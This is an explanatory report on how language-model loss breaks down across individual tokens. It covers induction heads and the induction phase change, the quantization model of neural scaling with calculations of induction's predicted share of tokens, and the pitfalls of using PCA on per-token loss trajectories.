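# Per-token loss decomposition and induction as a discrete skill in language models

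## Token losses, induction heads and the question of how much they explain

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers track progress with one number, the loss, which averages the error over a very large number of these predictions. This average changes in a surprisingly regular way, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted it with simple power laws in model size, data and computing power.

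A language model's average loss can change smoothly even when its losses on individual tokens do not. Decomposing the loss by token means examining individual predictions to find which ones improved, when, and through which skill. Induction is a natural test case. A model performs induction when it predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the same text, as when it predicts a surname after a first name because the full name has already appeared. Researchers know in some detail how models do this, and in many training runs they can see roughly when it starts, but they know less about how much of the loss it accounts for.

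### From single predictions to a mean

At each position in a document the model has seen all the earlier tokens and gives some probability p to the correct next one. The per-token loss at that position is

ℓ = −ln p

and its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one (base 2 would give bits). A model that is certain and right has a loss of 0. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The mean of these losses over a body of text is the cross-entropy loss, the number on the familiar training curve. It cannot reach zero on real text, since even a perfect predictor would face some choices that the context leaves open.

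If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.02 and 0.25, the losses are 0.69, 0.11, 3.91 and 1.39 nats, with a mean of 1.52. The third token accounts for 64% of the total. If the model then learns a skill that raises the third probability from 0.02 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss on that token falls by 3.22 nats. The mean falls by a quarter of that, 0.80 nats, because the skill affects one token in four.

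The same arithmetic holds at any scale. Call one particular token at one position in one document, together with everything before it, a token instance. If a test set holds N token instances and the loss changes on only n of them between two snapshots of a model, then

change in mean loss = (n / N) × (average change on those n instances)

A fall of 0.1 nats in mean loss could come from 5% of tokens improving by 2 nats each, or from half of all tokens improving by 0.2. Both cases change the mean by the same amount, but they suggest very different things about what the model learned. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from mean loss in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, which analyses models with up to 6 billion parameters.

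In real training, unlike in the example, losses rise on some tokens while they fall on others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far these changes cancel. They divided the net change in loss by the sum of the absolute changes on single tokens and subtracted the result from one. In models of 14 million to 472 million parameters, this figure rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during the early part of training in which progress slows sharply. At 0.95, the net change is only a twentieth of the total change on individual tokens. A count of the tokens that a skill "affects" therefore needs to separate improved tokens from worsened ones and set a minimum size for the changes it includes.

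### Three kinds of share

People who ask how much a skill matters may mean any of three quantities. Two of them are the share of tokens, which is the fraction of token instances that the skill improves, and the share of loss reduction, which is the skill's part of the total fall in mean loss between two snapshots. By the identity above, the share of loss reduction equals the share of tokens times the average improvement on those tokens, divided by the total fall in mean loss.

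*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) reports losses on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, for models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. Tokens with near-zero loss were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the mean loss. A skill that helps with a few hard tokens could therefore lower the mean loss much more than one that helps with many easy tokens.

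The third quantity is the share of in-context learning, and it needs a measure of its own. Models generally predict tokens late in a document better than early ones, because they have more context to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a score:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

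When the late loss is subtracted from the early loss, a higher score means that the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. The choice of tokens 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of the 512-token samples, and a text's language and type are usually clear by token 50.

A hypothetical example shows how far the three shares can diverge. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats wherever it applies, and it applies to 4% of tokens at position 50, 16% at position 500, and 10% on average across the text. Everything else the model learns in the same period lowers the loss by 0.3 nats at every position. The mean loss then falls by 0.5 nats, of which the skill supplies 0.2. The in-context learning score rises by 0.24 nats (0.32 at the late position minus 0.08 at the early one), all of it from the skill, because the other improvements are equal at both positions and cancel.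 The skill therefore applies to 10% of tokens but accounts for 40% of the fall in mean loss and 100% of the rise in the in-context learning score.

That cancellation also limits what the score can measure. Olsson and colleagues found that the score settles at about the same value in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicts better at every position. The score compares tokens 50 and 500, so it misses most of the larger model's advantage, which appears within the first ten tokens of the context.

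The score also does not measure few-shot learning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt and is often called in-context learning too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models and found that different internal components drive them. They recommend the plainer name "token-loss difference" for the score. Even if induction explained a large share of the score, we could infer little about how much of few-shot ability it explains.

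### How the induction circuit works

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones, gives each earlier position a weight, and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A head is said to "attend" to the positions with high weights.

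In the fragment "Nora Vance laughed and then Nora", where each word is one token, the likely next word is "Vance". The circuit predicts it in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head writes into each position a record of the token just before it. Position 2, which holds "Vance", now also carries the information that "Nora" came before. Position 3 carries "Vance", and so on.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final position takes the current token, "Nora", and compares it with those records. The record at position 2 matches, so the head attends to position 2.
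3. The head copies the token it finds there. This raises the model's score for "Vance" as the next token, and with it the probability.

The head attends to the word *after* the earlier "Nora", not to the earlier "Nora" itself, because it matches on the record from step 1. It then copies the token stored beside that record.

This procedure works on any pair of words that has occurred once in the context, even if one is a name that never appeared in the training data, where a table of common word pairs would be no use. Olsson and colleagues base their definition of an induction head on that property. They show a model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of language can't help, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and also raises the probability of the token it attends to.

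The gain on a single token can be large. If the circuit raises the probability of "Vance" from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss there drops by 3.9 nats. But the text might continue "Nora sighed", and raising the probability of "Vance" leaves less for "sighed". If the probability of "sighed" falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.7 nats. Induction lowers the loss on average because text repeats itself so much. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.7% of tokens in its training data completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context. This figure counts opportunities for induction and overstates the benefit, because it includes pairs like "of the", which a model can predict without looking back.

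A standard transformer needs at least two attention layers for this because of step 1. A head computes each attention weight from only two vectors, the one at the current position and the one at the position it might attend to. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 encodes "Vance" and perhaps its place in the sequence, but not the neighbouring "Nora", so the second "Nora" has nothing to match. An earlier head has to put that information there. GPT-2 appears to have a variant that uses positions instead, in which one head finds the position of the earlier "Nora" and another attends to the position after it. This variant also needs two heads in sequence.

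*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that suffices. In experiments, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the vector a head matches against could blend each token with the one before it, which is otherwise the job of a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

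In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the three-step account describes real heads in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, 99% remained. For the induction head, exact matching on one token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. The three-step account therefore covers most of what the induction head does in these models but leaves a sizeable remainder, so any count of tokens based on exact repetition will probably miss some of what induction heads do.

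### The induction phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In ordinary models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped early in training, from below 0.15 nats at roughly 2.5 billion tokens to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster, and this was the only place where the curve was not convex. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues call the episode a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

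Because the mean loss averages over so many predictions, a visible bump in it means that the loss changed on many tokens or changed a great deal on some. Losses on single tokens suggest what was happening. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the loss on the last token of "The Dursleys" dropped sharply during the phase change, since the name had occurred before. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The paper presents the passage as an anecdote, but both changes are what induction predicts.

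The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. In the small models of the same study the change came at about 1 to 3 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that its timing depends on how many sequences the model processes per update (the batch size, B) and how long they are (the context size, C), and not detectably on model size:

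training tokens at onset ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The formula gives about 46 million training tokens for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its predictions correlated with the observed onsets at r = 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues found that models gain more than 75% of their final in-context learning score during the training window in which induction heads form, but they give good reasons not to credit induction heads with all of that gain. The window might be when a model first learns to make its layers work together, and induction heads would then be only one of several results. Their larger models also had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, so events that look simultaneous may not have been.

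Şahin and colleagues tie the jump more closely to copying. When they computed the score only from positions where copying an earlier continuation could not give the right answer, the sudden rise in a normally trained model disappeared. This supports attributing a large share of this score to induction, but the other two shares cannot be determined from the score. A rise of 0.25 nats could come from a skill that lowers loss by 2 nats on the tokens it applies to, and applies to 12.5 percentage points more tokens at position 500 than at position 50. It could equally come from a 1-nat improvement and a difference of 25 percentage points.

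How large a share of tokens and of loss does induction account for? And is induction one discrete skill, or "quantum", as some researchers call an indivisible piece of knowledge that a model has either learned or not? The second question affects the first because a skill learned in stages accounts for a different share at each stage.

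## The quantization model and what it predicts for induction

The term "quantum" comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark tried to explain why mean loss falls smoothly as language models grow, even though particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. They proposed that a network learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, and that the mean loss averages over so many small jumps that none stands out. They took the name from Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. The theory predicts how many tokens each skill helps with, and induction is a good skill to test that prediction on.

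### Three assumptions

The theory starts from what Michaud and his co-authors call the Quantization Hypothesis:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. A well-trained network learns them in that order, so a larger network differs from a smaller one only in how far down the list it has got.
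3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law. A few quanta help on a great many tokens, and a very long tail of quanta help on very few tokens each.

Michaud and his co-authors thought the first assumption was probably the riskiest, because it applies to everything a network learns. They conceded that a smooth underlying process might explain the gradual improvement common in language models more simply than many hidden jumps would.

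### From use frequencies to a loss curve

Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let pₖ be the use frequency of the k-th, which is its share of tokens. The third assumption then becomes

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The positive number α sets how steeply the frequencies fall. The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, makes the frequencies add up to one.

They need to add up to one only if each token depends on a single quantum. Michaud and his co-authors call such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and call tokens that depend on several quanta polygenic. The basic derivation treats every token as monogenic. It also assumes that learning a quantum changes the loss on its tokens from b to a, with the same b and a for every quantum.

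A network with the first n quanta therefore has a loss of a on the tokens they serve and b on all the others:

Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens still waiting for their quantum. Replacing it with an integral gives

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor a falls as n^−α. This power law follows from the power law in how often text uses the quanta, with an exponent smaller in magnitude by one.

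Quanta can have equal effects on the loss even if the network's initial probability for the correct token differs between them. Suppose this probability is pₖ before the network learns a quantum, and learning it multiplies pₖ by a fixed factor. Every quantum then lowers the loss by the logarithm of that factor, and the power law holds. If learning a quantum instead makes the network certain of the token, rare quanta bring larger gains than common ones, but the result is still close to a power law, with a slowly varying logarithmic correction.

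To connect n with things that developers control, the theory needs an assumption about what limits the number of quanta. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N. The loss above the floor then falls as N^−α, so the parameter exponent is α.

Data works differently because rare quanta seldom appear in it. If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, and a training set of D tokens contains about D × pₖ examples of the k-th, the last quantum it can learn is the one for which D × pₙ = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so

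data exponent = α / (α + 1)

In a single pass over the data, loss scales with training steps with the same exponent as with dataset size, if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. The model predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, with no free parameter to adjust the difference.

### Induction as the first quantum

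In a 2026 essay, *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*, Michaud suggested that induction might be the first quantum. If it is, the formula predicts induction's share of tokens from the value of α. The 2023 paper reports a measured parameter exponent of 0.083 for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. It excludes the seventh and largest model because that model did not fit the curve.

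The following percentages are original calculations from the formula, not published measurements. With α = 0.083, ζ(1.083) is about 12.6. The first quantum would be needed for 1/12.6 of all tokens, or about 7.9%, the second for 3.7%, and the tenth for 0.65%. The first ten together would cover about 22% of tokens, and a network with a million quanta would still lack the quantum needed for about 30%. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

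A quantum's share of the total loss reduction depends on how much else the network has learned. With equal gains, the first quantum accounts for 37% of the reduction in a network with ten quanta, but only 11% in one with a million. Its share would fall to 7.9% only in a network that had learned everything.

These figures rest on all the simplifications in the derivation, and they fail in different ways:

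- **Monogenic tokens.** In real language models, the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic. If several quanta can help on the same token, their frequencies no longer have to add up to one. Induction could then help on 20% of tokens without taking any away from other skills.
- **Equal gain.** Suppose each quantum takes its tokens from a probability of pₖ to certainty. The first quantum still serves 7.9% of tokens, but it supplies only about 1.3% of the eventual fall in loss, because rarer quanta gain more per token.
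- **An exact power law from rank one.** This is the weakest link. The Pythia models presumably all have the most common quanta already, so the way their loss falls with size carries information about the tail of the distribution and almost none about its head. The first frequency could be twice what the formula gives and the exponent would hardly change.

Induction's rank is uncertain too. Predicting from the current word alone plausibly helps on more tokens than induction does, and if induction ranked second instead of first, its predicted share would fall by more than half. A measured share of 4% or 15% would therefore not be strong evidence against the theory.

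### A task built to fit the theory

Michaud and his co-authors first tested the theory on an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which they knew the quanta in advance. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 random task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, which selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular task bits is odd or even, and the network has to learn which three. The frequency of the i-th subtask is proportional to i^−1.4, which corresponds to α = 0.4 and makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

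Small networks with one hidden layer behaved much as the theory predicts. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Networks solved more subtasks when they were larger or had larger training sets. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging hides the drops. On 64 parity tasks of varying frequency, the transition in the weighted mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition on a single task.

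Michaud and his co-authors expected the number of steps needed to learn a subtask to scale as p^−1, where p is the subtask's frequency, so halving the frequency would double the number of steps. They measured p^−0.81, so halving the frequency multiplied the number of steps by about 1.75. The mean loss also fell faster than predicted, with a step exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

The slower growth in learning time explains only part of that second gap. Putting p^−0.81 into the derivation gives a step exponent of about 0.35, still well below 0.45. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the list of subtasks is finite. Once a network has learned most of the 500, few are left in the tail, and the loss falls faster than a power law. The other exponents also differed from the predictions. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was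 too high for small α, although the number of subtasks learned grew with the training set roughly as predicted. Michaud and his co-authors suspected that they had stopped training before the networks could learn some of the subtasks.

The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth power law, but it can't show that language works this way, because the experimenters built separate subtasks with power-law frequencies into the data. The same limitation applies to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), which treats the task mathematically.

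### Exponents measured on language

The relation between the parameter and data exponents is a fairer test, since nobody designed natural text to satisfy it. For Pythia, the theory predicts a step exponent of 0.077 from the parameter exponent of 0.083. The 2023 paper measured 0.037 to 0.06, so these language models improved more slowly with training than predicted, whereas the parity networks improved faster. The paper also surveyed exponents from earlier studies, but the results were too messy to support or refute the relation.

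The best-known pair of exponents comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how to divide computing power between model size and data. The study fitted the loss with a separate term for each, and found exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is reasonably close. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found problems with the original fit and repeated it, getting exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The quantization model now predicts a data exponent of 0.26, compared with the fitted 0.37. The new fit also conflicts with the basic theory because its data exponent is larger than its parameter exponent, which the theory doesn't allow.

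Minniti and colleagues derived a more general version that can absorb this result. In the basic theory every quantum costs the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples. If the cost in parameters grows with rank as k^δ and the number of examples needed grows as k^ε, the exponents become

parameter exponent = α / (1 + δ)

data exponent = α / (1 + α + ε)

The data exponent can then be larger than the parameter exponent if rare quanta take up sufficiently more parameters than common ones. But two measured exponents cannot determine the three unknowns α, δ and ε, so the relation cannot be tested until someone measures δ or ε separately. Minniti and colleagues kept both at zero in their tests, which used a hierarchical version of the parity task with three chosen values of α. The fitted exponents differed from the predictions by 1.4% to 5.7% for parameters and by 9.9% to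 26.7% for data, and the data exponents also depended on which part of the curve was fitted.

The theory does better when the question is how parameters and data interact. Chinchilla's formula adds one term for model size to another for data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. If quanta are what matters, extra data should help little when a network has no room for more of them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, built on Michaud's essay to write this as a single law. With N parameters and U unique tokens of training data,

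L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here E is the floor and A and B are constants. The expression in brackets is inversely proportional to the number of quanta learned, so it grows when either parameters or data are limited.

Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with repeated passes over four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The benefit of more data did grow with model size. The quanta law fitted the 20 results with a typical error of 0.013 nats, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla form, even with one fewer adjustable number. When fitted to the results for smaller amounts of text, it also predicted the losses at 400 million tokens better, with an error of 0.015 nats against 0.031.

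A variant that they call SoftQ did better still, with errors of 0.008 and 0.006. It adds a number ρ that controls how sharply the limit on learning switches from parameters to data:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The quantization hypothesis doesn't determine ρ. It doesn't determine the simpler joint law either, since Xu and colleagues chose a convenient smooth way to combine two separate limits. Their results are good evidence that parameters and data constrain each other, but much weaker evidence that what they constrain is a list of discrete skills. The experiments are also small by current standards, and they use so little text that the models train on it many times.

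These fits give quite different values of α, so they also give different predictions for induction. Each row below applies the formula for pₖ to one value, so the percentages are again this report's own calculations.

| Where α comes from | α | First quantum | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parameter exponent | 0.083 | 7.9% | 3.7% | 0.65% |
| SoftQ fit by Xu and colleagues | 0.14 | 13% | 6.0% | 0.95% |
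| Re-fitted Chinchilla, parameter exponent | 0.35 | 29% | 11% | 1.3% |

Much of the spread among the three exponents probably comes from how they treat the loss floor. The Pythia exponent describes the mean loss, while the other two describe the loss above a floor, which is the quantity used in the derivation. But the floor is hard to estimate. The SoftQ fit gives 0.31 nats and the re-fitted Chinchilla formula gives 1.82, on different text. The 7.9% figure is therefore the low end of a range that reaches almost 30%, and that range doesn't account for doubts about monogenic tokens or the head of the distribution.

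### Other sources of a power law

The quantization model assumes power-law use frequencies without explaining them. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes an explanation. Brill treats all possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points when the same rule correctly predicts both. Each cluster of linked points is a quantum. Percolation theory, which studies how random links form clusters, gives the cluster sizes. At a critical density of links, the sizes follow a power law, and on a high-dimensional grid α equals 1.

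That value is far above any measured on language, although the comparison is loose because Brill counts a network's effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert them into parameters. Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and a network improves by approximating a single function more and more finely. The loss still follows a power law, even though there are no quanta to learn one by one.

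*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent without using quanta. It uses two measurable properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The formula has no free parameters, and it closely matched the exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on two text collections. The quantization model, by contrast, requires first estimating α from a measured loss curve. A smooth power law in the mean loss is therefore poor evidence for quanta, and the case for them has to come from losses on individual tokens.

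### Skills that depend on other skills

In the basic theory, the quanta are independent, and only their frequencies determine the order of learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for leaving out how skills build on one another. This omission matters a great deal for induction, because induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the effect in a version of the parity task with composite subtasks. Four simple subtasks each required computing the parity of 4 bits, and a composite one required the parity of all 16. When they trained networks on all five subtasks, 27 of 40 learned the composite within 2 billion samples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it, even though every sample was an example of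 it. The networks trained on all five subtasks probably learned the four small parities and then combined them, so they never had to find a 16-bit pattern directly. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that dependencies in real data may be much weaker.

Minniti and colleagues built such dependencies into the theory. By their approximation, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to

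κ / p

where p is its use frequency and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. Learning to compute x⁸ illustrates κ: the function is hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a network that can already square a number. Frequency still matters. In their parity experiments with no hierarchy, more frequent tasks came earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In a two-level hierarchy the order depended on the data. When the dependent tasks were only 1.1 times as frequent as the tasks they built on, networks learned the simpler tasks first. When they were five times as frequent, networks mostly learned the dependent tasks first, apparently by a direct route that skipped the intermediate step.

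Induction could therefore be the most used skill without being the first one learned. At α = 0.083 the first quantum is used 2.1 times as often as the second, so if induction is the first quantum, a network would still learn the second one earlier if induction were more than 2.1 times as difficult at that point in training. Language models learn short word sequences before longer ones, and induction heads can form only after a previous-token head does. If models learn induction late, that would contradict the original rule that networks learn the most used quanta first, but not the prediction that induction helps on more tokens than any other skill. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their version on natural language, where they expect some complex skills may develop gradually from many half-learned routines.

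## Finding the main directions of change in per-token loss

A run with 200 saved snapshots and 10,000 test tokens produces 2 million losses, too many to read one by one. It helps to start by asking which losses change together and whether the pattern of improvement shifts at some point in training. Olsson and colleagues studied this with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising many measurements with a few, and found a sharp shift during the induction phase change. PCA is good at locating such a shift, but it does not show how many tokens were involved.

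### From losses to a path

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 text examples of 512 tokens each and pick one random position in each. These 10,000 token instances stay the same for every model and snapshot.
2. Run a snapshot on all the examples and record its loss on each chosen token. The resulting list of 10,000 numbers is the snapshot's per-token loss vector.
3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix. Twelve small models with 200 snapshots each gave 2,400 rows. Six larger models, with 14 or 15 snapshots each, went into a separate matrix.
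4. Apply PCA to each matrix and plot every snapshot by its position on the first two components. Joining one model's snapshots in order gives its path through training.

Taking one token per example prevents a document that keeps repeating one name from supplying dozens of nearly identical entries. But a random position in a 512-token example has only about 256 tokens before it on average, so the sample offers fewer chances for induction than long documents do.

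Comparing models by their losses also avoids a problem with comparing their weights. Two networks can behave identically with quite different weights, and a small model's weights don't correspond to a large one's. But any two models that split text into the same tokens can be compared by their losses on the same 10,000 tokens. Olsson and colleagues trace this approach to earlier work by Erhan and colleagues.

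PCA is easiest to picture with two tokens. Each snapshot is a point on a graph, with its loss on one token on the horizontal axis and its loss on the other on the vertical axis. If the two losses fall together during training, the points lie close to a sloping line, and a snapshot's position along that line describes it almost as well as the two original numbers. The direction of the line is the first principal component. Dyer and Kording (2023) give the general definition in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. The first component is the direction of unit length that captures the most variance, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance.

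With 10,000 tokens, the points lie in a space of 10,000 dimensions. If xₛ is the loss vector of snapshot s and m is the average of all the loss vectors, the first component is the unit vector v that maximises

Σₛ ((xₛ − m) · v)²

Each snapshot's score on the component is (xₛ − m) · v, where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The vector v has one entry per token, and the entries largest in absolute value belong to the tokens whose losses change most along that direction.

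### The turn and the tokens behind it

In every model with more than one layer, the path turned abruptly during the phase change. The one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such turn. Olsson and colleagues had marked the phase-change window using the in-context learning score, so they did not choose it to fit the PCA plot.

The one-layer models also help to rule out the learning-rate schedule and the training data as causes of the phase change. In the small models, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion training tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change. All models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order. If the schedule or the data had caused the change, the one-layer models should have shown it too.

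A turn means that the mix of improving and worsening tokens changed, but the plot does not show which tokens they were. In the Harry Potter passage, a first example, the loss fell on "The Dursleys" and rose on the first "Mrs Potter". Most of the changes in that passage were on tokens that occur in it several times.

These two changes partly cancel in the mean loss, but the loss vector keeps both. For more systematic evidence, Olsson and colleagues used the 10,000 sampled tokens and removed attention heads one at a time.

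### The before-and-after vector

For each small model, they subtracted the loss vector at the start of the phase change from the one at the end and scaled the result to unit length. This before-and-after vector is the direction in which the model's losses moved. They then removed a head, recorded the change in losses, and took the dot product of that change with the before-and-after vector. The dot product was negative for induction heads, which means that removing one moved the losses back towards where they were before the phase change.

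An invented example with three tokens shows what the projection measures. All figures are in nats.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean change | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase change | −2.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −0.33 | +3.0 |
| Removing head A | +1.5 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.20 | −1.6 |
| Removing head B | 0 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.60 | 0 |

Removing head A reverses slightly more than half of the phase change. Removing head B raises the mean loss three times as much, but its projection is zero because the increase follows a different pattern. The projection therefore measures how closely a head's effect matches the phase change, not how much the head contributes to the mean loss.

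Olsson and colleagues removed heads in a way that understates how much previous-token heads contribute to induction. They ran the model normally and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to use their saved weights. A previous-token head contributes to induction mainly by determining where the induction head attends, and the saved weights preserve that contribution. Removing a previous-token head therefore leaves much of induction intact, even though the circuit cannot form without one.

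The projection is not specific to induction. In the six-layer model without MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), ablating one head had an effect much like reversing the phase change, even though that head developed late in training and did not meet the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues could not explain this. In the four-layer model with MLP layers, the effects were far less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models. They did not run these ablations on the larger models because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than model size.

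### Why a component is not a count

PCA works with squared changes, so it gives large changes on a few tokens much more weight than small changes on many. Suppose that between two snapshots, 100 of the 10,000 tokens improve by 3 nats each and the other 9,900 improve by 0.2 nats each.

| | 100 tokens | 9,900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per token | 3 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Share of tokens | 1% | 99% |
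| Share of loss reduction | 13% | 87% |
| Share of squared change | 69% | 31% |

The small group accounts for 300 of the 2,280 nats of total improvement (13%), but 900 of the 1,296 units of squared change (69%). Reading the 69% as the group's share of the improvement would overstate that share about fivefold, and reading it as the group's share of tokens would overstate it by a factor of 69. Squaring also removes the sign, so a token whose loss rises by 3 nats adds as much to the squared change as one whose loss falls by 3.

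A component can mix several skills, even when a model learns them at separate times. If we run PCA on three snapshots of the same imaginary model (one before any improvement, one after the 9,900 tokens have improved, and one after the 100 have also improved), the first component explains 80% of the variance. The 100 tokens account for 82% of its squared weight and the 9,900 account for the rest, so it mixes the two skills. Along the second component, the large group improves while the small group gets worse, which never happened in this model. PCA produces such mixtures because it requires the components to be at right angles and their scores to be uncorrelated, and training need not satisfy either condition.

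The choice of snapshots also affects the components, because each snapshot counts equally. The small models have evenly spaced snapshots, so their components mostly reflect the later, slower part of training. In the larger models, the number of training steps doubles from one snapshot to the next, which gives early training much more weight. The same skill could therefore account for a different share of the variance in the two analyses even if the models learned the same things.

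### Could PCA produce the turn by itself?

Dyer and Kording warn that the patterns PCA produces can look simple and intuitive and still mislead. One such pattern is particularly relevant here. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes steps in random directions in a space with very many dimensions. One might expect PCA to find nothing of interest, but most of the variance falls on the first few components. For a long walk, the share of component k is

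6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The scores also vary smoothly, with the score on component k after t of n steps proportional to cos(πkt/n). A plot of the second component against the first is therefore a parabola that turns halfway through the walk.

The parabola can appear without randomness. The shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the points, and in a random walk the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. If the loss on each token drops once, by the same amount, and the drops are spread evenly over training, the squared distance between two snapshots is proportional to the number of tokens whose losses dropped between them, and so to the time between them. A steady succession of small skills, which is roughly what the quantization model describes, would therefore produce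 the same parabola as a random walk, and both paths would turn in the middle although nothing special happened there.

The turn that Olsson and colleagues found came earlier than a plain random walk would produce. Their small models trained on about 10 billion tokens with evenly spaced snapshots, so a random walk would turn at the midpoint, 5 billion tokens, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion. This favours a real turn, but not decisively. Models usually change faster early in training, and a random walk whose steps shrink over time would also turn earlier. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that walks with exponentially shrinking steps closely resembled the full training path of a simple linear model.

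The larger models give weaker evidence. The middle snapshot of the 15 is at step 4,096, or about 4.3 billion tokens for the models that kept a constant number of tokens per step. This is inside the phase-change window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so a walk with equal changes between snapshots would also turn there. The window also spans only one doubling of training, which leaves too few snapshots to tell an abrupt turn from a gradual one.

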